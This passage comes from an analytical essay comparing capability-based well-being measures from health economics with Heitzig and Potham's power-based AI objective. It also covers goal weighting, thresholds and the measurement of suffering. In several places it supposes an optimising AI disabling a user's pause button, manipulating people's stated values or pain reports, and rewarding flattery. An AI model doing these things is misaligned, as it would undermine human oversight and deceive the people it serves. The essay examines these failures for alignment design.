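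The rules can lead to different choices even when everyone accepts the same scores. Suppose a council can afford only one of two schemes. One would raise 100 people from quite a lot of love, friendship and support to a lot, and the other would raise 30 people from none to a little. On the UK tariff, a year of the first scheme is worth 3.9 years of full capability (100 × 0.0386) and a year of the second is worth 3.6 (30 × 0.1203). A council that maximised the total would choose the first, while one that wanted a decent minimum would choose the second. A council that cared only about equality would also choose the second, but it would have to count it as progress if the people with the most love, friendship and support lost some of it while nobody else gained.

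### Years of sufficient capability

*Assessing sufficient capability* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2015) turns the idea of a decent minimum into a method. It combines the idea of a shortfall, taken from poverty research, with length of time, as in the QALY. The analyst picks a profile of answers that counts as enough and treats any higher answer as if it were at that level. The analyst then divides every entry in the tariff by the total for that profile, so that the profile scores 1 and having no capability still scores 0.

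Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with two thresholds for ICECAP-A, 33333 and 22222, which score 0.849 and 0.442 on the original tariff. Being settled and secure in a few areas of life (level 2) is worth 0.101 on that tariff. This becomes 0.101 ÷ 0.849 = 0.119 under the higher threshold and 0.101 ÷ 0.442 = 0.229 under the lower one.

A year at or above the threshold counts as one year of sufficient capability. The method caps each attribute separately, so a high level of one cannot make up for a low level of another. Someone with full capability in everything except enjoyment, of which they have only a little (44442), scores 0.89 on the original tariff, which is higher than the score for 33333. With the threshold at 33333, they score 0.90, below the 1 that marks sufficient capability.

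The cap does not apply to length of life, so a person with sufficient capability gains a full unit from every added year, at any age. Williams, by contrast, would have given lower priority to people who had reached a "fair innings", which he put at 70 years.

### Two treatments and four answers

Mitchell and colleagues compare two imaginary treatments, each of which costs $1 million and helps 100 patients for a year. Treatment A is an effective medicine for a mild health problem and raises each patient's autonomy by one level. Treatment B is for a moderate health problem. It does less for health but involves fewer hospital visits and stays, and raises each patient's attachment by one level. The table shows the patients' starting levels and the value of each gain.

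| Treatment and step | Patients | Original tariff | Threshold 33333 | Threshold 22222 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: autonomy, level 1 to 2 | 20 | 0.077 | 0.091 | 0.175 |
| A: autonomy, level 2 to 3 | 40 | 0.072 | 0.085 | 0 |
| A: autonomy, level 3 to 4 | 40 | 0.032 | 0 | 0 |
| B: attachment, level 1 to 2 | 40 | 0.120 | 0.142 | 0.272 |
| B: attachment, level 2 to 3 | 40 | 0.093 | 0.109 | 0 |
| B: attachment, level 3 to 4 | 20 | 0.039 | 0 | 0 |

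Averaged over all 100 patients, the gains are:

| What counts | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Capability | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Sufficient capability, threshold 33333 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Sufficient capability, threshold 22222 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

B scores higher than A on every measure except health. Switching from health to capability reverses the decision, and the thresholds only widen B's lead. B's gain rises from about 1.6 times A's to 1.9 and then 3.1 times, because B has twice as many patients at the bottom level. The council's two schemes better illustrate how a threshold can decide the outcome, since the scheme for 100 people is worth nothing when the threshold is set at 33333.

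In the last two rows, B's gain seems to grow from 0.09 to 0.11 as the threshold falls, although 60 of its 100 patients no longer count. This is only because the unit has shrunk. Measured on the original tariff, the gains that still count under the lower threshold average 0.048, about half of B's full gain. The smaller unit makes no difference when an analyst compares A with B on one scale. But if a health service paid the same price for a year of sufficient capability as for a year of full capability, it would make help for the worst-off look better value.

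In *Maximising health or sufficient capability in economic evaluation* (2017), Goranitis, Coast and colleagues tried the method on real data about treatment for drug addiction. Helter and colleagues report that the gain was largest in years of full capability, smaller in years of sufficient capability and smallest in QALYs. Some of the improvement must therefore have been above the threshold for sufficient capability.

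### Where the line falls

Mitchell and colleagues chose their two thresholds only for illustration and suggested that researchers ask the public where to set the threshold. The health economist Philip Kinghorn did this with 62 people in eight one-day workshops, described in *Using deliberative methods to establish a sufficient state of capability well-being* (2019). Delegates from each workshop then met and agreed on 33333 as the threshold.

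Their reasons were of different kinds. They did not want to leave anyone in a morally indefensible condition, and they hoped that people who received help could give something back. They also wanted to avoid state intrusion, keep people's incentive to help themselves, and be realistic about what public services can improve. The last is a doubtful reason for lowering a threshold. If services are bad at relieving loneliness, that affects what a council should spend on them, but a lonely person does not have enough friendship just because the council can't provide it.

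The line also determines how many people have a claim. Of 69 people at a later set of workshops in the English West Midlands, 15 rated their own lives below 33333. A line at 22222 would exclude many people most of us would consider badly off, such as someone with a little friendship, a little pleasure and independence in only a few things.

### Gains that count for nothing

Under the higher threshold, the measure records no gain when someone goes from quite a lot of enjoyment to a lot. Most people would be glad of the improvement, so it seems odd for a measure of well-being to leave it out.

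Kinghorn and Afentou (2021) reply in *Eliciting a monetary threshold for a year of sufficient capability*, using those later workshops. They asked participants how much of a local authority's existing budget they would spend to lift one person from 11111 to 33333 for a year, and then how much to lift that person to 44444. After discussion, the averages were £31,140 and £31,512. Ten participants later met to settle on final figures. Seven supported £33,500 for a year of sufficient capability. Their average for a year of full capability was £36,150, but five of the ten refused to go above the first figure. Valuing the extra capability at the same rate as the rest of the scale would have given about £39,400 (£33,500 ÷ 0.849).

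In Kinghorn and Afentou's view, participants thought the gains from reaching a life at 44444 were worth having but were unwilling to spend public money on them. The distinction is sensible, since a council can decline to pay for something without denying that it is good. But the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Before anyone named a figure, the researchers had explained where the sufficient level was, that members of the public had helped to set it, and what it implied for spending. Participants who then refused to pay for more may have been following the rule they had just heard.

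### People who cannot reach the line

A threshold could also fail people who will never reach it. A woman with advanced dementia may never again be independent in many things, whatever help she has. If a service counted only the people it raised to the threshold, it would score best by ignoring her and concentrating on people just below it.

Mitchell's version avoids this because it counts partial gains. His chapter in *Defining the Value of Medical Interventions* (Schildmann, Buch and Zerth, 2021) describes the rule as maximising capability up to the sufficient level. If the woman goes from no independence to independence in a few things, the gain is 0.091 a year, slightly more than the 0.085 for someone who goes from independence in a few things to independence in many.

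But the two gains are so close that cost will usually decide between them. If helping the woman costs four times as much, the service will help the other person. The rule ignores surpluses, but it doesn't guarantee anybody a minimum. Among people below the line, it gives the worst-off little priority beyond what the tariff already gives them. Mitchell presents it as a way to pursue efficiency and fairness with a single figure. It does combine them, but a society that believed it owed each person a decent minimum would need a stronger rule.

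### One person's last bit

Heitzig and Potham set no threshold. Their AI calculates each person's shortfall as 2^(−ξI), where I is the person's power in bits and ξ is the inequality parameter. It then adds up the shortfalls, and combined power falls as this sum rises.

They prove that some losses are beyond compensation. Take one person and k others, who all have 1 bit, enough to choose between two goals. Their shortfalls add up to (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ). If the first person falls to 0 bits, her shortfall alone becomes 2⁰ = 1. The others can bring their own shortfalls close to zero by gaining power, but never all the way, so the new sum is always greater than 1. If the old sum was no greater than 1, combined power must have fallen, however much the others gained. The condition is

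(k + 1) × 2^(−ξ) ≤ 1, which means k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

With ξ = 2, k can be as high as 3, so no gain to three other people, even unlimited power, makes up for one person losing their only choice.

The protection disappears quickly as more people stand to gain. With four others and ξ = 2, the old sum is 5 × 1/4 = 1.25. If each of the four rises to 2 bits, the new sum is 1 + 4 × 1/16 = 1.25, which is just as good. Any further gain makes the new outcome better, so the AI could take away one person's only choice to give four others slightly more than four options each instead of two. With a hundred others, an increase from 1 bit to about 1.02 each is enough. To protect one person against any gain to everyone else alive, ξ would have to be about 33, and the AI would then give almost no weight to anyone but the least powerful.

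Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. A right normally holds however many people would benefit from violating it, but this protection holds only until the number who would benefit exceeds a limit the designer has picked.

### Enough is different from equal

The proof also holds at higher scores. Suppose four people have 10 bits each, or 1,024 options, and one of them drops to 9 bits, or 512. With ξ = 2, no gain to the other three can make up for this, because the sum depends only on how far she has fallen behind. With a threshold below 9 bits, her drop would not count as a loss, because 512 options would still be enough.

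The two approaches also differ in how they value gains to people who have very little. With the threshold at 33333, going from 11111 to 22222 adds 0.52 and going from 22222 to 33333 adds 0.48. In Heitzig and Potham's sum with ξ = 2, a person's first bit removes 0.75 of shortfall, the second 0.19 and the third 0.05. The AI therefore gives the worst-off much higher priority than the badly off, which the sufficiency rule hardly does, but it has no threshold above which gains stop counting.

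They also avoid the fault in pure equality. Under one of their axioms, combined power rises whenever anyone's power rises and nobody else's changes, so weakening the strongest person is never an improvement in itself. If the AI is dividing resources between two people whose bits rise in proportion to what they receive, it will share equally. It favours an unequal split only if concentrating the resources increases power steeply enough.

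### Stopping short of the maximum

Both groups have reasons for not simply pursuing the highest score. Sufficiency is a judgement about what people are owed. Heitzig and Potham's restraint comes from doubt about their own measure and about the AI's model of the world. Under their soft maximisation, the AI chooses between actions at random, with

probability of an action ∝ 2^(βQ)

where Q is the long-term power, in bits, that the AI expects to follow from the action, and β is the degree of maximisation. If one action scores a bit higher than another, the AI is twice as likely to choose it when β = 1 and 32 times as likely when β = 5.

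A lower β makes the AI less likely to exploit errors in the measure or the model, but more likely to do things that are disempowering even by its own measure.

Choosing at random is a crude safeguard, because it does not steer the AI towards whatever the formula has missed. It can also fail badly when there are many poor options. Suppose one action is the best and a thousand others are each 5 bits worse. With β = 1, each of the thousand is only 1/32 as likely to be chosen as the best one, but the AI is about 31 times as likely to choose one of them as to choose the best. NICE does not apply its numbers mechanically either, but it has a committee consider the case, and the committee may notice what the score has left out.

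### Someone who wants to be left alone

A retired woman who answers 33333 on ICECAP-A and has 10 bits of power may have all the options she wants and prefer that people stop offering her more.

Raising her to 44444 would still count as a gain of 0.15 a year for a service that maximised full capability, but as no gain under the sufficiency rule. The sufficiency rule fits the question in Kinghorn's workshops, where participants looked for a level at which a person would have no further claim to public support.

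Heitzig and Potham's formula has no such level. For one person on her own, combined power is

P = −log₂ 2^(−ξI) = ξI

so the inequality parameter just multiplies her bits, and the eleventh is worth as much as the second. The same holds for long-term power if the change is permanent. An AI that could double her options would be just as likely to do it as if she had only two.

The AI would leave her alone more if it also looked after a man with 1 bit, because with ξ = 1, another bit for him reduces the sum 512 times as much as another bit for her. But it would do so only because it had someone worse off to help, and a personal assistant with one user would have no one else to help.

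Heitzig and Potham could answer that being undisturbed is a possible goal, and they expect their AI to get out of people's way. The best test of this is their analysis of a pause button. The button gives a person one extra bit of power, because she can choose whether the AI is running, but she loses the AI's help while it is paused. They find that the AI will usually allow the button, unless it predicts that she will use it too often or its help adds too much to her power. Suppose she would keep the AI paused almost all the time, and its help would raise her from 10 bits to 13. She has 11 bits with the button and 13 without it, so the AI disables the button. In this case, it would leave the button working only if its help added less than one bit. A person who wants to be left alone is therefore the most likely to lose the button, however much power she already has.

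The sufficiency rule gives a service no reason to bother her, but it also gives no reason to avoid harming her as long as she stays above the line. If a neighbour of hers answered 44444 and an intrusive care scheme left him independent in many things instead of completely independent, the original tariff would record a loss of 0.032 a year and the sufficiency rule would record none. A council could even bring him down to 33333 to save money, and the rule would still record no loss. Heitzig and Potham's sum would register any loss of power, however much he had.

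Heitzig and Potham also mention using power as a constraint. The AI would help its user with whatever she seemed to want, but could take only actions that kept expected long-term power at least as high as if everyone's present combined power continued. Such an AI could leave the woman in peace, since it would have no duty to add to her options. But it would have to form beliefs about what she wants, which their main proposal avoids. Because the constraint applies to combined power, it could also allow one person to lose power if others gained enough. Heitzig and Potham warn that a rule against any decline may be impossible to satisfy, for example if everyone the AI looked after were growing old.

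## Which features an AI objective could borrow, and what each would cost

A designer who found the health measures persuasive could copy their features one at a time. Heitzig and Potham's formula for one person's goal-attainment power is a convenient starting point, because it already contains a set of goals that a designer can edit:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

Several of the features amount to putting a weight w(g) on each goal:

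I = log₂ Σ w(g) × C(g)^ζ

If every weight is 1, this is the original formula. Heitzig and Potham suggest only one of the changes below, weighting goals by how likely a person is to hold them. The calculations use their setting of ζ = 2 and leave out the discount for delay.

### A short list of goals

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that the choice of goals in the set matters a great deal. In its example, an assistant can arrange a person's surroundings in two ways. In the first, the routes to her four possible goals are blocked, but she can flip any of seven switches unrelated to those goals. In the second, the routes are open and the switches are frozen. Over three steps, the switches give her 9 bits of channel-capacity empowerment and the open routes only 3.7, so an assistant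 that maximised this quantity would choose the first arrangement and put all four goals out of her reach.

Goal-attainment power favours the open routes only because the set of goals leaves out the switches. Heitzig and Potham have suggested treating every state of the world as a goal, so that nobody can tamper with the set. The measure would then favour the switches again, because three steps are enough to reach any of 64 switch settings, compared with five states when the routes are open.

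A designer could instead allow only goals from a list of valued capabilities. With ICECAP-A, the goals would be its 1,024 possible profiles. The questionnaire gives full marks for both a career abroad and a life near one's family to someone who could have either but not both. Using whole profiles as goals would avoid this. A list can also leave out capabilities that nobody should expand. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, give the example of becoming a hitman. A neutral formula counts this like any other goal, although the victims' loss of power would weigh against it.

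The drawback of a list is that it gives no weight to anything left off it. Al-Janabi and colleagues left out people's concern for the kind of world they live in, such as whether prisoners get a trial, partly because a new drug would not affect it. A widely used AI system might well affect it, so a list that suits a health service could be too narrow for an AI. An AI could also game the list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot that maximises goal attainment can manipulate the choice of goals, for instance by getting easy ones onto the list.

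### Weights from the public

If the goals are ICECAP-A profiles, the UK tariff can supply their weights. A life with company would then count for more than one without it, and Sen's dreadful options would add little to the value of a set of good ones.

Even with weights, several mediocre lives can outscore an excellent one. Someone who can attain only 44444, which is worth 1, scores log₂ 1 = 0, while someone who can choose between three profiles worth 0.4 each scores log₂ 1.2 = 0.26. Squaring the weights reverses this ranking, because the three profiles then total 3 × 0.16 = 0.48, but seven such profiles would still outscore 44444 (7 × 0.16 = 1.12). The tariff can't determine how steep the weights should be, because its respondents judged the features of one life at a time and not the value of having several lives to choose from.

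Weights violate Heitzig and Potham's neutrality axiom by design, and they usually break composition additivity too. Bits from two unrelated parts of life add up only if the weight of a combination is the product of the separate weights, but ICECAP tariffs add their entries instead of multiplying them.

A more practical problem arises for people whose values differ from the average. Suppose a man lives alone by choice, with complete independence and no love, friendship or support. An AI could arrange for neighbours to hold his keys and look in every day, which would give him a little support but leave him independent in only a few things. On the tariff he gains 0.120 for attachment and loses 0.105 for autonomy, so the AI would count this as an improvement. A health service that used the same numbers might fund a visiting scheme, but he could refuse to join it, whereas the AI would be applying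 the numbers directly to his own home.

### Freedom from suffering as an item of its own

Suppose a designer gives a weight of 4 to every goal that includes being free of severe pain and a weight of 1 to the rest. The woman who could have either a painkilling implant or a lamp then gets the following scores:

| Situation | All goals weighted 1 (bits) | Pain-free goals weighted 4 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
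| Always in pain | 2 | 2 |
| In pain half the time, at random | 1 | 2.32 |
| Always in pain, but can switch a lamp on and off | 3 | 3 |
| Can switch her pain on and off | 3 | 4.32 |
| Never in pain | 2 | 4 |

The AI would now fit the implant before the lamp, and it would no longer prefer constant pain to intermittent pain. A weight of 3 would make the two kinds of pain score equally. The change also helps people with no power left to lose, because a patient who can do nothing scores 0 bits in unavoidable pain and 2 bits without it.

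This version of the formula also works well for the man whose painkiller makes him drowsy. He can attain four goals in pain, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits, or three without pain, which gives log₂ 12 = 3.58 bits. With both options available, the total is log₂(4 + 12) = 4 bits, so the AI would offer him the drug and let him decide whether to take it. The formula measures whether relief is available, whereas the ICECAP questions on suffering measure what a patient experiences.

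But a weight of 4 means that relief from severe pain is worth as much as having four times as many options. No one has surveyed the public about that exchange rate, and a single weight would treat back pain and a burn as equally bad. Setting the weight of painful goals to zero would avoid choosing a rate, but then anyone in unavoidable pain would score log₂ 0, which is minus infinity, and the AI would sacrifice everything else to give that person a small chance of relief. The AI also has to recognise pain, often from what people tell it, so it could raise the score by discouraging people from reporting pain.

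### An open choice of zero

To place death on the scale, a designer could choose a level I₀ that is as bad as being dead and count each year as

I − I₀ while the person is alive, and 0 after death

Someone's death would then no longer raise the score by ending their record. The designer would also have to publish I₀, the formula's zero point, which takes almost no work. Otherwise users can't tell where the formula sets its zero.

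Allowing values below zero has a much more serious drawback, and it makes sense only if the scale already accounts for suffering. On the unweighted scale, setting I₀ at 1 bit would give −1 for every year in which a person had no power, including the years of a contented person with profound disabilities. With pain-free goals weighted 4, the same zero point gives that person +1 a year and gives −1 only to the patient in unavoidable pain.

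Even then, an AI that maximised the total would score higher if anyone died whose remaining years it expected to score below zero. A health service that uses negative weights can decline to pay for a treatment, but it does not act on patients directly. A designer might have the AI use negative values when deciding how to relieve pain, and set them to zero whenever survival is at stake. The AI would then be indifferent between agony and death, and between milder pain and death, while ranking milder pain above agony. Those three judgements are inconsistent, but safer than a consistent set that rewards killing. Adding up years also loses the priority that Heitzig and Potham's formula gives to times when people have least power.

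### A threshold, and a measure for the dying

To add a threshold of enough, a designer only has to replace I with the lower of I and a chosen level I*. If I* is 10 bits, an AI gains nothing by pressing new options on a woman who already has 10 bits and wants to be left alone. It also has no incentive to disable her pause button or to preserve it, and its score would not fall if someone dropped from 20 bits to 10. An AI that chooses at random between actions with equal scores could often cause such losses, so the designer also needs a rule against taking options away.

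A designer could have the AI switch to different goals and weights, such as those of ICECAP-SCM, when it expects a person to die soon. Being with people who care and having made one's preparations would then count for much more than being able to open a window. But the switch itself could change the score. If a patient scores 0.37 on the ordinary measure and 0.60 on the one for the dying, the AI could add 0.23 by reclassifying her, without doing anything for her. It might also be slow to recognise that someone was dying if the switch lowered the score. Letting the patient decide when to switch would remove this incentive, but many people die unexpectedly or never want to say that they are dying.

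### Asking the person

All these weights come from somebody other than the person affected. A designer could replace them with weights based on that person's own answers. A mother could say that she would accept severe pain for ten more years with her children, and the man who prefers to live alone could state that preference. Heitzig and Potham's AI already asks questions, but only to check that an instruction was not a mistake.

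The familiar drawbacks are that some people can't answer and that others have adapted to a narrow life. A new drawback is that the AI can raise the score by changing the answers. Suppose a woman gives a weight of 0.8 to a hard goal, which she has a 30 per cent chance of attaining, and 0.2 to an easy one, where her chance is 90 per cent. Doubling her chance of attaining the hard goal would add 0.9 bits to the score. Persuading her to swap the weights would add 1.5 bits, and might be much easier.

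The designer can remove this reward by having the AI judge the future by the weights the person holds today. But people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, and the AI would then keep using weights that she had given up.

### How much the AI would have to understand

The main objection to a list with weights is that the AI has to know what its goals mean. If it misunderstood "friendship", for example, it could spend years giving people something else. Heitzig and Potham want their AI to rely as far as possible on which states of the world can follow which, and with what probability, because they think a machine can infer this more robustly than what a state means to somebody.

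Heitzig and Potham also want to avoid models of particular people's goals, which may be wrong and would require data about each person. They would derive the set of possible goals from general statistics, such as those a language model has already learned. This is a sensible precaution, but their objective still depends on the AI's understanding of people, because the AI needs a model of how people behave when they pursue a given goal. In the earlier version of their work, they included habits and social norms in that model and acknowledged that these are "semantically loaded". They also warn that a badly trained world model or a convenient set of goals could lead to wishful thinking. Since every version of the objective depends somewhat on the AI's understanding, the dispute is about how much it should.

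Their middle way is to let the AI start out ignorant and learn which goals a person is likely to have. The weights become probabilities:

I = log₂ Σ p(g) × C(g)^ζ

Jill wants to be an engineer but could also teach, nurse or practise law. Suppose the AI becomes 97 per cent sure that she wants engineering and gives each of the other careers a 1 per cent chance. Losing those three options would then reduce her measured freedom by 0.04 bits, compared with 2 bits under the neutral formula. Losing engineering would reduce it by 5.1 bits, compared with 0.4. The AI would protect what she wants much better, but would give almost no weight to her unused options, which were the reason for measuring freedom.

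Heitzig and Potham mention that the AI could also unlearn at an adjustable rate. One way is to mix the estimate with an equal chance for every goal. If the equal chances make up a fifth of the mixture, Jill loses 0.28 bits when the other three occupations become unavailable. A designer could use this to move gradually from an AI that only empowers people to one that only assists them, but would have to decide where to stop.

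An AI can also learn only so much from behaviour. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that if a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of observable behaviour, watching someone can reveal at most one bit about the goal, whereas identifying one of a hundred equally likely goals takes 6.6 bits. A man who has not left home for ten years also behaves like a man who dislikes going out. An AI that learned from him would stop protecting his chance to travel, which is the problem of adaptation that led Sen away from utility.

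### A model built on life plans

In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023), by contrast, think that an assistant that helps people reach any goal at all may give them nothing important. For example, a speaker that plays music on command adds an option, but for many users it doesn't advance the plans they care about. Their formal model is meant to separate such trivial benefits from meaningful ones.

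In the model, a person's resources, her own characteristics and the conditions of her society together determine which combinations of functionings she can choose. Reading library books, for example, takes sight, literacy, a library and a way of getting there. Within this capability set, London and Heidari mark out two groups:

- Lives that keep her above a minimum level on each of Nussbaum's ten central capabilities. The minimum can be lower for someone whose disability puts the usual level out of reach.
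- Her best available life plans, judged by her own considered values. A life belongs here if no available alternative is at least as good for all her goals and better for one of them.

Two conditions then apply to anything an AI system does to a person. If she can live above the minimum, the system must leave her at least one such life. For each of her best life plans, it must also leave her a life at least as good by her own values. The second condition limits losses above the minimum, which a threshold alone does not. It would forbid a council or an AI from reducing a completely independent man to "enough" independence if his plans depended on the difference. But it would not protect Jill's other occupations if engineering served all her goals better.

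The model handles paternalism more carefully than a formula that weighs lost options against risk. London and Heidari describe a man who steps onto the wrong train while deep in conversation and is pulled off by a friend. They consider this justified because the friend knows where the man wants to go, the man is missing a relevant fact, there is no time to tell him, and a tug on the arm does less harm than the wrong train. An AI that withheld equipment from an experienced climber would usually fail this test, since the climber knows the risk and there is time to talk. London and Heidari allow that society may sometimes prohibit very dangerous climbing, if the same conditions hold.

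A person's considered values can differ from what she happens to want at the moment. Someone who expects to send regrettable messages when drunk can install software beforehand to block them. This suggests a better way for an AI to ask people what they want, which is to take their instructions in advance and follow them later. The AI would still have to judge which of two conflicting wishes is the considered one.

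London and Heidari refuse to merge a person's goals into a single number, because some interests should not be traded away. As with Sen's pairing rule, this leaves many outcomes unranked, and an AI often has to choose anyway. It could use the two conditions to rule actions out and some other objective to choose among the rest, much as Heitzig and Potham suggest using power as a constraint. But London and Heidari say they do not currently intend anyone to automate their criteria, and they expect serious ethical and technical problems if someone tries. They disagree with Heitzig and Potham about what benefits people, but they wrote their model to help ethicists and engineers understand each other, and do not claim that a machine can safely apply it.

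Ratti and Graves also leave the interpretation to people. They would have a company's ethicists and social scientists audit a system by asking what users must already have to benefit from it. One American algorithm used past health spending to estimate how ill patients were. This worked only for people with access to care, and the algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients. Ratti and Graves also imagine a program that selects diabetic patients for meal deliveries. Its developers might assume that everyone has a freezer and a microwave, and so fail people in insecure housing. An auditor can find such a mistake with Nussbaum's list and some knowledge of the patients' lives. The audit uses the list without giving an AI a score to maximise, but it depends on auditors having the authority to change the system.

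### Who writes the list

Nussbaum's ten capabilities include life, bodily health, affiliation, play and control over one's environment. She thinks human dignity requires a threshold level of each, whatever the average citizen would prefer. Ratti and Graves explain that, on her view, a surplus of one capability cannot make up for a shortage of another. This rules out using a single weighted total, as an ICECAP tariff does. Ratti and Graves also admit that it is unclear where the thresholds lie.

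Sen thought people should choose which capabilities matter through public reasoning, for a particular purpose, and be able to revise their choice. Ingrid Robeyns, a philosopher and economist, proposed criteria for drawing up lists instead of a list of her own. Under her criteria, whoever draws up a list should state and defend it openly, justify their method, and suit the level of detail to the purpose. They should leave out nothing important, and draft an ideal list before cutting it down to what they can measure, so that others can see what they cut.

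ICECAP-A does fairly well by these criteria. Its developers published their interviews and explained their exclusions, but they interviewed only adults in England and had health and social care in mind. In *Envisioning Communities*, Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) would have the people affected by each project decide which capabilities count. They are wary of adding up preferences, partly because totals favour majorities and people might prefer different things if their circumstances were better.

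Their approach suits a project with one identifiable community, such as an app for reporting forced labour on fishing boats. It is harder to apply to a general assistant with users in every country, where a separate list for each community would still leave minorities within it outvoted. *Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes AI that actively supports human flourishing, but the paper declines to choose between theories of the good life, including those based on a list. That is reasonable for a research programme, but an AI that acts on a score can't leave the question open, because its choices will imply some set of weights even if nobody wrote them down.

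A fixed list prevents an AI from influencing the standard for its own performance, an advantage that such a list lacks in public policy. If the list were open to revision, an AI could influence it by summarising the public's views or chairing public discussions. But a fixed list also preserves its authors' mistakes.

### When a questionnaire becomes a target

A hip implant in a clinical trial can't adapt to the questionnaire used to assess it. An AI rewarded for better answers can improve the patient's life, but it can also influence her answers or her standards. ICECAP-A lets people decide how much love, friendship and support is "a lot". If an AI persuaded a lonely woman that one phone call a week was a lot, her score could rise by 0.131, as much as if she had made several close friends. The AI might also raise her score by becoming her friend, since the question does not specify who must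 provide the support.

AI companies have met this problem with simpler signals. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes turning heart reactions in a chat service into a training target. Users seldom give hearts, but the developers chose them because a large service still collects enough for training, and because hearts are clearly positive and correlate with whether users come back. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a project to improve chatbots already in public use, reports that models of user approval were unsuitable as a direct target. People often gave a thumbs-up when saying goodbye, so the models rewarded flattery. People also tended to rate a final answer and ignore the clarifying questions before it, so the models favoured long answers over questions, and an AI trained on them would learn not to ask people what they want. The developers now use these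 models only as one of several scores for ranking possible replies.

A capability questionnaire measures a person's life better than a thumbs-up does, but users' answers to it can shift for similar reasons. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), about 980 people talked to an AI for 28 days. The share who would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent. Preference for AI rose more among people assigned to discuss personal matters than among those assigned to avoid them. The effects were small, and some participants may have found a kind of help that suits them, but the results show that using an AI can change the preferences by which people would later judge it.

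Shorter contact can also affect what people say they value. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) randomly assigned 200 adults either to discuss a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini or to read a fixed AI-written response to it. Everyone then wrote advice and completed a questionnaire about their values. The conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities towards more personal concerns, though nobody had designed the chatbots to do this. If an AI's objective took its weights from a survey at the end of a conversation, those weights would partly reflect the AI's own influence.

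Weights can fail under optimisation even if nobody influences the answers. On the UK tariff, a life with no enjoyment but full capability in the other four attributes (44441) scores 0.82, while a life with a little enjoyment and one step less in each of the others (33332) scores 0.76. Few treatments would offer a patient that exchange, so the tariff's inability to reflect interactions between attributes does limited harm in a trial. An AI searching thousands of possible plans would find such exchanges wherever they raised the score, and could remove the last enjoyment from someone's life to maximise the other attributes.

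One precaution is to keep the questionnaire out of the objective. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a similar check for deployed systems, based on how often people attain the goals they pursue and how many goals they would satisfy by chance. They recommend using it only for monitoring, because a measure becomes unreliable once a system is rewarded for scoring well on it. Independent researchers could likewise survey an AI's users with ICECAP-A and keep the answers out of its training. If scores fell, the developers would know that something was wrong, but somebody would still have to find the cause and correct it. If developers repeatedly adjusted the system until scores rose, they would slowly end up optimising it for the questionnaire again.

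### What researchers have tested

The evidence is strongest for features that health economists have already used. They have shown that ordinary people can complete short capability questionnaires and agree on a threshold, and that surveys can produce weights. This evidence does not show how an AI would behave if it maximised a measure built from these features.

Researchers have tested AI empowerment objectives without these features, mostly in games and small simulated worlds. Heitzig and Potham have not yet tested their objective, including their suggestion to learn people's goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. Channel-capacity empowerment picked the same best state as a measure of how clearly events reveal a person's goal only 58 per cent of the time, even though every outcome was a possible goal and the environments were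 not designed to make the measures disagree. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues did not test weights from the public or a measure of suffering.

*Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (2025) comes closer to a working list. It builds Nussbaum's ten capabilities into a simulation of homelessness policy, in which simulated people act to restore the capabilities they lack. The simulation is meant for comparing policies, so it does not show what would happen if an AI pursued the list when dealing with real people. Ratti and Graves illustrate their audit with an invented company. Of the approaches here, only training on user approval has been tried in a widely used product, and the *CharacterFlywheel* team stopped using it as a direct target.
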